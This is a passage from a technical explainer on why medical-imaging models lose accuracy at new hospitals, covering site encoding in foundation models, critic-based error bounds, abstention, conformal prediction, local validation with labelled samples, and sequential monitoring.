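They also examined the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the most common label among the images with the most similar embeddings. If the centre made no difference, about 20% of the neighbours that caused an error would come from the same centre as the misclassified image. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest such neighbours did. Only one of the ten models, Virchow2, had embeddings in which an image's 50 nearest neighbours were more likely to share its type of cancer than its centre.

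Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, compared 20 models on 20,400 images from Camelyon, the collection of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals. They could tell tumour from normal tissue with a balanced accuracy of 93% to 99%, and identify the hospital with a balanced accuracy of 91% to 100%. Since every model encodes both, Grisi and colleagues measured which has more influence on the embeddings. Let a be an image's average distance to the nearest images of the same tissue type from other hospitals, and b its average distance to the nearest images of the other tissue type from the same hospital. The image's margin is

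(b − a) / (b + a)

For example, if a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the margin is 0.2. The margin is positive when tissue type matters more than the hospital, and negative when the hospital matters more. The median margin was positive for 13 of the 20 models and ranged from −0.44 for Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH. Even for Virchow2, 12.9% of images had a margin of zero or less. The study from 2025 used different data and measures, so although its result looks worse, the comparison doesn't establish that newer models have improved.

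Identifying the hospital from an embedding doesn't prove that pretraining taught the model to encode it. Grisi and colleagues also tested DINOv2-B, which was trained on ordinary photographs, and could identify the hospital from its embeddings with 91% balanced accuracy. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that the scanning site of a brain MRI can be identified even from a network with no pretraining. The differences between sites are in the images, and almost any detailed description of the images will preserve them. According to the same study, "site" covers the scanner, its settings and the people each centre recruited, so some of what identifies a site may be medically relevant.

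Radiology models show a similar pattern. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that a linear classifier on chest X-ray embeddings identified the scanner's manufacturer from 15 options with 85.7% accuracy and the institution from 37 with 46.6% accuracy. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) attributes the failure of brain-MRI foundation models on new datasets to how they encode the content of images from each dataset.

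### Does this lower accuracy at new hospitals?

A classifier can ignore information in an embedding, so encoding the hospital isn't necessarily harmful. The danger is greatest when the hospital predicts the label in the training data. Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which the correlation between hospital and label ranged from none to complete, then measured how much accuracy the classifiers lost on test data. Classifiers lost less if their foundation model had a higher median margin. On Camelyon, the rank correlation between the margin and the accuracy retained was 0.88 at familiar hospitals and 0.64 at unfamiliar ones. They expected the relationship to be weaker at unfamiliar hospitals, where classifiers must also cope with images unlike those in training.

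Removing the correlation between centre and label from the training data is not always enough for a classifier to generalise to new centres. In a related test on prostate biopsies, a classifier built on Prov-GigaPath had a balanced accuracy of only 54.8% on data from outside the training centres, even when the training data contained no such correlation.

Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, measured more directly how much accuracy is lost when a classifier moves between hospitals. They trained classifiers at one hospital to distinguish two subtypes of lung cancer or two subtypes of kidney cancer, and tested them at others. The table gives balanced accuracy on small images of tissue.

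| Foundation model and task | Same hospital | Another hospital | Another hospital, after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI, lung | 82.7% | 78.8% | 84.9% |
| UNI, kidney | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96.5% |
| CONCH-v1.5, lung | 80.5% | 76.2% | 84.3% |
| CONCH-v1.5, kidney | 93.2% | 86.0% | 96.9% |

The drops range from 3.5 to 7.2 points. Differences in staining and scanning are likely causes, although the hospitals' patients and tissue samples may also have differed. The drops can't come from a change in prevalence, because both subtypes were equally common in every set, or from a correlation between hospital and label, because each classifier learned from only one hospital.

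For the last column, Vardi and colleagues fine-tuned the foundation model with unlabelled images from the target hospital. They reduced the maximum mean discrepancy between the hospitals separately for each subtype, using the classifier's predictions in place of the missing target labels. Most of the results exceed the original model's accuracy within one hospital, but this comparison favours adaptation because the original model was not fine-tuned.

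The experiment also fits the theory about label frequencies. When the two subtypes were split 70/30 in the target images, the gain for UNI on lung cancer fell from 6.0 points to 1.7. A hospital's case mix could be more uneven.

Training on more hospitals also seemed to help. Without any adaptation, lung cancer classifiers trained on four hospitals and tested on a fifth or sixth had accuracy 1.4 points below the same-hospital figure with UNI and 2.6 points below with CONCH-v1.5. With one training hospital, the gaps were 3.9 and 4.4 points. The classifiers trained on four hospitals had also seen four times as many images, so the variety of hospitals may not fully explain the smaller gaps.

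Other recent studies are more positive. Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve pathology foundation models on images altered in eleven realistic ways. The models were consistently more robust than older convolutional networks and generalised better to new domains, though increasing model size brought diminishing returns. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes in staining and scanning. It describes the robustness of UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN as encouraging, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

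Several attempts to make embeddings less dependent on the scanner or hospital have kept the embeddings medically useful. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) reports that reducing scanner differences improved predictions of a lung cancer mutation for each of five foundation models. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that fine-tuning made every tested model more consistent across centres and only slightly changed how well the embeddings separated tissue classes. These results show that much of the hospital signature isn't needed for diagnosis, but they don't bound the error at a new hospital.

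### A model that did better elsewhere

*Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* (2021) describes a network trained on X-rays from PERCH, a study of childhood pneumonia, to classify children's X-rays by the WHO's pneumonia categories. Its AUCs were 5% to 11% higher on a separate set of images from the WHO than on held-out PERCH images.

The researchers traced the improvement to the labels. Human readers agreed on more of the WHO images, which suggests that these were easier to classify. The model also did better on the PERCH images that readers agreed on. Standard definitions of each category probably helped too, because they make two sites less likely to label the same image differently.

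The result is a negative shift gap, but new equipment or new patients may still have affected the model. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on clear images and 70% accurate on ambiguous ones, and half of the source images are clear. Its source accuracy is 82.5%. If new equipment lowers its accuracy by 3 points on both kinds of image but 90% of the target images are clear, its overall accuracy rises to 89.5%. At a third hospital with the same equipment and the same proportion of ambiguous images as the source, its accuracy would fall to 79.5%.

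### Why do several assumptions fail together?

The table matches the main clinical causes to the assumptions they threaten.

| Clinical cause | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners and staining | A classifier can identify the scanner from almost any slide | Overlap fails |
| Prevalence | Pneumonia labels on 34.2% of X-rays at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH | Label shift: similar images imply different risks |
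| Coding, diagnostic criteria and treatment | One hospital counts possible pneumonia as pneumonia | Concept shift, which correcting for prevalence can't repair |
| Hospital markers correlated with disease | Metal tokens on X-rays | A relation looks invariant in training and fails at a new hospital |

Yoon, Oh and colleagues (2023) classify shifts in a similar way in *Domain Generalization for Medical Image Analysis*. They put differences in scanners and populations under covariate shift, and differences in diagnostic criteria under concept shift. They add that a shift is often hard to attribute to a single cause.

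A hospital's role determines both its patients and its procedures. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable scanners, because the patients were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. This one difference in patients changed the equipment, the prevalence of disease and probably its severity. Mount Sinai's labels also followed a looser standard than those of the other two hospitals, because the program that assigned them counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. Dwork and colleagues likewise describe a "Harvard–Stanford problem", in which a tool built at one institution may do worse at another. The reasons they list include the chemicals used to collect specimens as well as diet, environment and genetics.

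Correcting for a difference in prevalence can fail when hospitals also define the label differently. Mount Sinai gives 34% of its X-rays a pneumonia label. Suppose that 24 of those 34 percentage points are cases that NIH would also count, and the other 10 are only possible cases. Developers who correct for prevalence would treat all the labelled patients as typical sick patients, but NIH would count about 29% of them as healthy. The estimated error rate for sick patients could therefore be far from the true one.

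Several causes of shift can also act together over time, which makes them hard to separate. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* (2023) retested a model on a larger and more recent set of X-rays, and its AUC on standard images fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The researchers considered the date of the images, immunisation, age, sex and disease severity as possible causes. An older population might fit the covariate shift assumption, but if immunised patients have milder disease, X-rays of infected patients will look more like those of healthy ones, which violates the label shift assumption.

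An apparent scanner effect may be caused by an error in the image metadata. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) found that performance was 6% lower on X-rays from Fujifilm scanners than on those from the manufacturer with the best results. It suggests that this happened because the files wrongly described some original Fujifilm images as "derived". If so, reweighting the scanners would not fix the error.

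Developers who are unsure which assumption holds could compute one bound for covariate shift and another for label shift, then rely on the larger. This is safe if at least one assumption holds and its bound can be computed. That condition isn't met between Mount Sinai and NIH. The change in AUC rules out pure label shift, and covariate shift can hold only trivially, because the hospital's signature makes every image unique to one site. In that case the two sites' images don't overlap, so reweighting can't give a bound.

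Wang and Mao's bound allows the inputs and the labels to shift together, but it is infinite if no image could come from both hospitals.

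## What can be promised once data from the new site are available?

A hospital considering a model can supply its own data. Unlabelled charts and scans are usually available at once, but labels take clinicians' time or depend on outcomes that are months away. Any promise based on unlabelled data alone must assume something about the labels, because the two pneumonia worlds would still look the same in such data. But one such promise is easy to compute for an ordinary neural network and has a good record on image benchmarks.

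### Bounding the error with a critic

The promise comes from Rosenfeld and Garg, whose critic an earlier section introduced. They define the disagreement discrepancy between two models as

Δ(h, h′) = P_T(h ≠ h′) − P_S(h ≠ h′)

If h′ is the true labelling rule, every disagreement is an error, so Δ is exactly the shift gap of h. Nobody knows the true rule at the target, so the method puts the critic in its place:

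1. Record the finished model's answers on source and target cases.
2. Train a critic to give the same answers on the source cases and different answers on the target cases. The critic is a linear classifier that uses either the network's internal features or its final output scores.
3. Repeat this with different settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out cases.
4. Add the critic's discrepancy to the model's source error.

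With n_S held-out source cases and n_T target cases, the bound is

R_T(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + Δ̂(h, critic) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) )

Suppose a model errs on 8% of source cases, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source cases and 20% of target cases. With 5,000 cases from each hospital and 99% confidence, the bound on target error is the 8% source error plus the 18-point increase in disagreement plus 4.8 points for sampling error, or about 31%. With only 68 target cases, the sampling term alone would be about 19 points.

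The "almost" in the title *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds* refers to the assumption that the true rule's discrepancy is no larger than the critic's. Rosenfeld and Garg also assume that one labelling rule holds in both domains. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) removes this second assumption but adds the joint error λ to the bound.

The critic bound can be much tighter than the H∆H bound because it concerns a single model. In the earlier example of a network that represents shape and brightness, the H∆H bound was 100% for a model that made no errors. A linear critic that agrees with this model on all the bright source images can label every dark target image "sick", but it can't reverse the model's answer on all of them. If half the target images belong to sick patients, the critic disagrees with the model only on the other half, so the bound is 50%, which is still far above the true error of zero.

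### How often did the bound hold?

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets. Most contain pictures of everyday objects, and one contains satellite images. The only medical dataset is Camelyon17, where the networks trained on images from three hospitals and then classified images from two others.

They compared the bound with methods that estimate target accuracy without any guarantee. The simplest, average confidence, is the mean probability that the network gives to its chosen label across the target cases. In 2022, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed a better method, average thresholded confidence (ATC). Suppose a network is correct on 90% of source cases, and its confidence is above 0.7 on 90% of them. ATC then uses 0.7 as a threshold. If confidence is above 0.7 on 82% of target cases, ATC predicts a target accuracy of 82%.

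The table leaves out networks trained to make the domains look alike. "Safe" predictions are those that didn't overstate the accuracy.

| Method | Average distance from true accuracy | Share of predictions that were safe | Average overstatement when unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic bound, using features | 28.1 points | 100% | none |
| Critic bound, using output scores | 15.0 points | 98.9% | 0.1 points |
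| The same without the sampling term | 8.3 points | 75.6% | 7.2 points |
| ATC | 6.7 points | 30.0% | 8.4 points |
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12.2% | 11.8 points |

ATC's predictions were the closest to the true accuracy on average, but about 70% of them were too optimistic. The critic bound with output scores held about 99% of the time, in line with its confidence level. But a network with a true error of 10% would typically get a bound of about 25%, which may be too high for a hospital to approve a good model.

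A team could make ATC safer by subtracting a fixed margin from every prediction. Rosenfeld and Garg tried this, choosing the margin for each dataset from the results on the other ten. With a margin meant to make 95% of predictions safe, 94.4% were safe. The average distance from the true accuracy was 15 points, the same as for the critic bound. The unsafe predictions still overstated accuracy by 8.8 points on average. ATC fails when a network is confident for the wrong reason, as when a pneumonia model recognises the hospital's metal token, and more target data wouldn't correct this failure.

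The 98.9% figure is weak evidence about medicine, because only two of the targets were new hospitals. Rosenfeld and Garg could sometimes use target labels to confirm the assumption afterwards. Among shifts with at least 500 target cases, they confirmed it for 55.7% when the critic used features and for 25.7% when it used output scores. For the remaining shifts, they could not tell whether the assumption held.

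### When the critic misses the danger

The assumption is least plausible for domain-adversarial networks such as DANN, because their training removes the differences that a critic would exploit. For these networks, the bound that uses output scores was safe for only 75% of shifts. The bound that uses features was safe in every test, but the earlier potassium example shows that it can fail too. In that example, the aligned feature has the same distribution at both hospitals, so every critic that uses it has a discrepancy of zero. The bound on error would therefore be close to 0% even though the model is wrong about every target patient.

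Training can also fail to find the best critic, because it can't maximise a count of disagreements directly and minimises a smooth loss instead. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that with more than two labels, the critic that minimises Rosenfeld and Garg's loss may not have the largest discrepancy, even with unlimited data. The problem affects inputs that are somewhat more likely in the target than in the source, up to 1.8 times as likely when there are ten labels.

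For example, suppose one group of patients makes up 40% of the source and 60% of the target, a density ratio of 1.5. The best critic disagrees with the model about the whole group, which gives a discrepancy of 20 points. A critic that minimises the loss agrees with the model about the group, so the bound is 20 points lower than it should be.

Marchant and colleagues propose a loss without this flaw. Across 130 combinations of shift and model, it gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of cases. With either loss, however, the bound failed more often than promised when δ was small. This differs from the original result, perhaps partly because the 130 combinations seem to include domain-adversarial networks. Marchant and colleagues also altered some of the target images to make the bound fail, and conclude from these tests that its assumptions may not always hold in practice.

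Mishra and Liu try to tighten the bound. They argue that a critic shouldn't disagree with the model about target cases that look like source cases, because the model's training should have worked there. Their method trains a domain classifier and gives less weight to disagreement on target cases that the classifier can't tell from source cases. On ten of the image datasets, none medical, and one set of online comments, the average distance from the true accuracy fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points. But the share of safe predictions also fell, from 98.9% to 93.4%, although the bound was meant to hold 99% of the time.

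### Raising an alarm

A hospital may not need a performance figure if it can learn that the model is unsuitable. Detectron trains critics to disagree with the model on a small sample of target patients while staying accurate on the source. Critics can nearly always disagree with the model somewhere in such a small sample, so the test compares their disagreement with what critics achieve on fresh source samples. It raises an alarm if they disagree significantly more on the target.

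Marchant and colleagues tried the test on a heart-disease dataset with five levels of severity. With their loss, the AUC for separating shifted samples from unshifted ones was 0.91 for samples of 10 patients, 0.98 for 20 and almost exactly 1 for 50. With the older loss, it was 0.82, 0.91 and 0.995. A hospital could therefore run such a test within days of connecting a model. But the test can only detect changes in the inputs, and the lack of an alarm doesn't guarantee any limit on the model's error.

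### Accepting or rejecting the whole site

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a kind of learner that does provide such a limit. The learner sees labelled source data and unlabelled target data, then either rejects the target or accepts it and returns a model. It must meet two conditions with high probability:

- If it accepts, the model's target error is at most ε.
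- If the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, it accepts.

In the earlier cut-off example, when the true cut-off is 0.3, all the rules that fit the source data give the same answers on the target, so the learner can safely accept. When the true cut-off is 1.5, the rules that fit the source data disagree on half of the target inputs, so the learner rejects.

The region where the plausible rules disagree is hard to find when there are many features, so Klivans and colleagues also use a simpler check. The learner compares the averages of the features and of their products in the two domains, and accepts if they are close enough. With 100 features, it compares 5,150 averages for products of up to two features, counting squares, and about 4.6 million for products of up to four. The check works for model classes that low-degree polynomials approximate well, including linear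 classifiers and small decision trees.

These results allow any target distribution, but the source inputs must follow a known, convenient distribution, such as a normal distribution or a uniform one over yes-or-no features. Hospital records don't follow such distributions. Some classes are also much harder to learn in this way than by ordinary training. For example, if adding a yes-or-no symptom can change the label from healthy to sick but never from sick to healthy, the running time must grow exponentially with the number of symptoms.

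The first condition also assumes that one rule in the class gives the true labels in both domains. Without that assumption, the limit on the error grows with λ, and Klivans and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. In the thermometer example, a learner that uses cut-off rules would accept in both worlds, but λ is at least 99% in world B, so acceptance there gives no guarantee about the error.

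Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, makes the promise somewhat stronger. For each model f in the class, take the share of target cases on which h and f disagree and subtract the source error of f. The largest result is the shift multiaccuracy error of h, which developers can estimate without target labels. The target error is at most

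R_T(h) ≤ shift multiaccuracy error + λ

In the earlier example of two identical hospitals, where the best model errs on 10% of patients, the H∆H bound on error was 30%. Training a model to have a low shift multiaccuracy error lowers the guaranteed maximum error to about 20%. All of that 20% is λ, and estimating λ still requires labels from the target hospital.

### Declining to answer for some patients

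Rejecting a whole hospital because of a few unfamiliar patients would be wasteful, so *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the model abstain on individual cases. Its algorithm, Rejectron, trains a model in the ordinary way and then looks for another rule that agrees with it on the source but disagrees on many target cases. This is almost the same search as for a critic, but the algorithm abstains on every case where the two rules disagree instead of adding the disagreement to a bound. It repeats the search until it finds no other such rule.

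In the pneumonia example, Rejectron would abstain on the children, as long as the class includes rules that treat children differently from adults.

The guarantee limits the sum of the share of source cases on which the model abstains and the share of target cases it answers wrongly to at most ε. The second share is calculated over all target cases, including those on which the model abstains. If the model answers 2% of target cases wrongly and abstains on 60%, then 5% of its answers on target cases are wrong.

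No guarantee can set a fixed limit on how often the model abstains at the target, because the right response to a completely unfamiliar population is to abstain on everyone. The share of patients on whom the model abstains can exceed the share at the source by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two domains in the probability of any set of patients. Between Mount Sinai and NIH, this distance is close to 100 percentage points because their X-rays are easy to tell apart. Under the theorem, a model trained at one could therefore abstain on every X-ray from the other.

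Abstaining also requires more data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ε shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) for a class of VC dimension d and n cases from each domain, compared with d/n for ordinary learning of a perfect rule. With d = 100, reaching ε = 5% therefore takes 40,000 cases instead of 2,000, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can do much better. They also show that if the best rule errs on 1% of cases in each domain, the guaranteed sum must be at least on the order of 10%.

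Abstentions may fall mostly on groups that are underrepresented in the source data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that this can itself be harmful, and in such cases they recommend collecting more diverse training data or not using machine learning.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that accepting or rejecting a whole domain is exactly as hard as abstaining on individual cases if the learner must work for any source distribution. Whether this also holds for a known source distribution is an open question.

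### Prediction sets

A model can also answer with a prediction set, which is a list of labels, such as "viral or bacterial pneumonia", that contains the true one with a chosen probability, called its coverage. The standard method, conformal prediction, works with any model. Suppose developers have 999 labelled source cases that they didn't use in training. They give each case a score that is high if the model assigned a low probability to the true label. For 90% coverage, they take the 900th smallest score as a limit. A new patient's set contains every label whose score is at or below the limit.

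If the new patient comes from the same hospital, their score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it is within the limit at least 90% of the time. The 90% is an average over patients, so if a fifth of patients are children, the sets could cover 95% of adults but only 70% of children.

In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to covariate shift with a known density ratio. Each source case counts in proportion to its weight, which might be 4 for a child and two-thirds for an adult, as in the earlier reweighting example. The calculation also includes the new patient's weight and treats that patient's score as if it were above any limit. Coverage then stays at 90% or more.

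When overlap is poor, the promise still holds but the sets become useless. If the new patient has more than 10% of the total weight, the 90% limit is infinite and the set contains every label, so the doctor learns nothing from it. In the earlier example of 100 slightly shifted measurements, this would happen to about 60% of target patients, even with a million source cases.

Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues showed in 2023 how much coverage can be lost when the density ratio is unknown. For independent cases, the loss is at most twice the average total variation distance between the calibration cases and the new patient. Developers may give some cases more weight if they fix the weights in advance. Suppose a hospital's patient population shifts by at most one percentage point a month in total variation distance. If the calibration cases come evenly from the past 12 months, the average distance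 is at most 6.5 points, so a 90% prediction set has at least 77% coverage. If they come evenly from only the past three months, it has at least 86% coverage.

A sharper form of the result compares only the scores, so two hospitals' X-rays can look completely different without affecting coverage. But the scores depend on the true labels, so a hospital can't check how far the scores have shifted without labelling some cases.

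### What 400 labelled cases can promise

Local labels make most of these assumptions unnecessary. Suppose a hospital picks 400 of its own patients at random, finds out their true labels and compares them with the answers of a finished model. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured error rate is within 6.8 percentage points of the true one at 95% confidence:

√( ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 400) ) = 0.068

The formula doesn't depend on the source, so the new hospital can have different scanners, a different prevalence and a different definition of pneumonia, and its X-rays don't have to overlap with the training data. If the model is wrong about 40 of the 400 patients, an exact binomial calculation gives a somewhat narrower interval than the formula does, from 7.2% to 13.4%.

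Four hundred labels are enough to test a finished model, although in the worst case they would barely help to train one. The hospital can also compare several finished models on the same patients. For ten models, the margin that holds for all of them at once is 8.7 points. But if developers use the 400 cases to retrain the model, they need new cases to test it.

The same cases can calibrate prediction sets, and the guarantee of 90% coverage then holds at this hospital without any density ratio. The guarantee applies to coverage averaged over possible calibration samples, but with 400 cases the true coverage will usually be within about 3 points of 90%.

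Unlabelled data are still useful before the test. A hospital could compute the critic bound for several products and label cases only for the most promising. It could also have doctors look closely at patients for whom the critic and the model give different predictions. Those patients aren't a random sample, so they shouldn't count towards the 400.

### What the local test leaves out

A model can have a low overall error rate and still miss every case of a rare disease. If 1% of patients have the disease, a model that never flags anyone has an error rate of 1%. A random sample of 400 patients would contain about four who are sick, and even if the model catches all four, the hospital can be 95% confident only that it catches at least 47% of all such patients. Estimating that share to within 6.8 percentage points takes 400 sick patients, or about 40,000 patients picked at random. Drawing 400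 sick patients from past records would take less work, but that sample would leave out patients whose disease nobody found.

Subgroups have a similar problem. If 5% of patients are on dialysis, the sample contains about 20 of them, and the margin for that group is 30 points. If the hospital examines 20 groups of this size and wants all the margins to hold at once, each margin grows to 41 points. To narrow them, it would have to sample extra patients from the groups it cares about most.

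The labels may also be missing or wrong. Suppose 40 of the 400 patients never return for the test that would confirm their diagnosis, and the model is wrong about 36 of the other 360. Its error rate in the sample is 9% if it was right about all the missing patients and 19% if it was wrong about all of them. Formulas for sampling error do not include this uncertainty. A hospital that confirms diagnoses only for the patients the model flags has a worse problem, because it will never find the cases the model misses.

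Some labels arrive late. A hospital may know within days whether a patient had sepsis, but it takes years to learn whether a cancer came back. By then, the hospital may have different scanners and treatments, so the test results may not apply to its current patients. Using the model can also change the labels. If doctors treat flagged patients early and prevent sepsis, those patients will look like false alarms.

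### Watching for change

A hospital can detect later changes by continuing to label a small random sample. Running a separate test every month raises too many false alarms. Suppose the acceptable error rate is 10%, the model's true rate is exactly 10%, and each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in two years is 71%.

Sequential tests let the hospital check the results after every case. For example, it could start with a score of 1, then multiply the score by 2 each time the model is wrong and by 8/9 each time it is right. If the true error rate is 10%, the score stays the same on average, since 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. An inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939 then guarantees at most a 1 in 20 chance that the score ever reaches 20, however long the hospital continues. If the error rate is 20% from the start, the score usually reaches 20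 after roughly 70 cases. At 15% it takes nearly 800, though a hospital that cares about smaller changes can choose multipliers that detect them sooner.

This score reacts slowly if the model does well for a long time first. After 1,000 cases with an error rate of 5%, the score would be so small that a rise to 20% would take about 1,800 more cases to detect. The usual solution is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, a 1950s method called CUSUM. Resetting guarantees an eventual false alarm, so the hospital needs a higher alarm level. If the level is 10,000 and the error rate is at most 10%, at least 10,000 cases pass on average before a false alarm. A rise to 20% then takes about 210 cases to detect. A hospital that labels ten cases a week would notice after about five months, plus any delay in obtaining the labels.

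Monitoring therefore limits how long a large increase in the error rate is likely to go unnoticed, but it doesn't guarantee that the rate will stay low, and patients may be harmed before an increase is detected. Hospitals can shorten the delay by labelling more cases, or by also running a test such as Detectron on unlabelled cases and labelling extra cases when it raises an alarm.

Medical-device regulators have moved in the same direction. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on each device's performance throughout its lifetime. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance in January 2025 recommending that makers of AI-enabled devices report performance in relevant subgroups and explain how they will monitor performance after release. The FDA also lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control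 plan, which describes the updates they intend to make and how they will test each one. These duties fall mainly on manufacturers, and none of these documents requires every hospital to test a model on a random sample of its own patients before using it.
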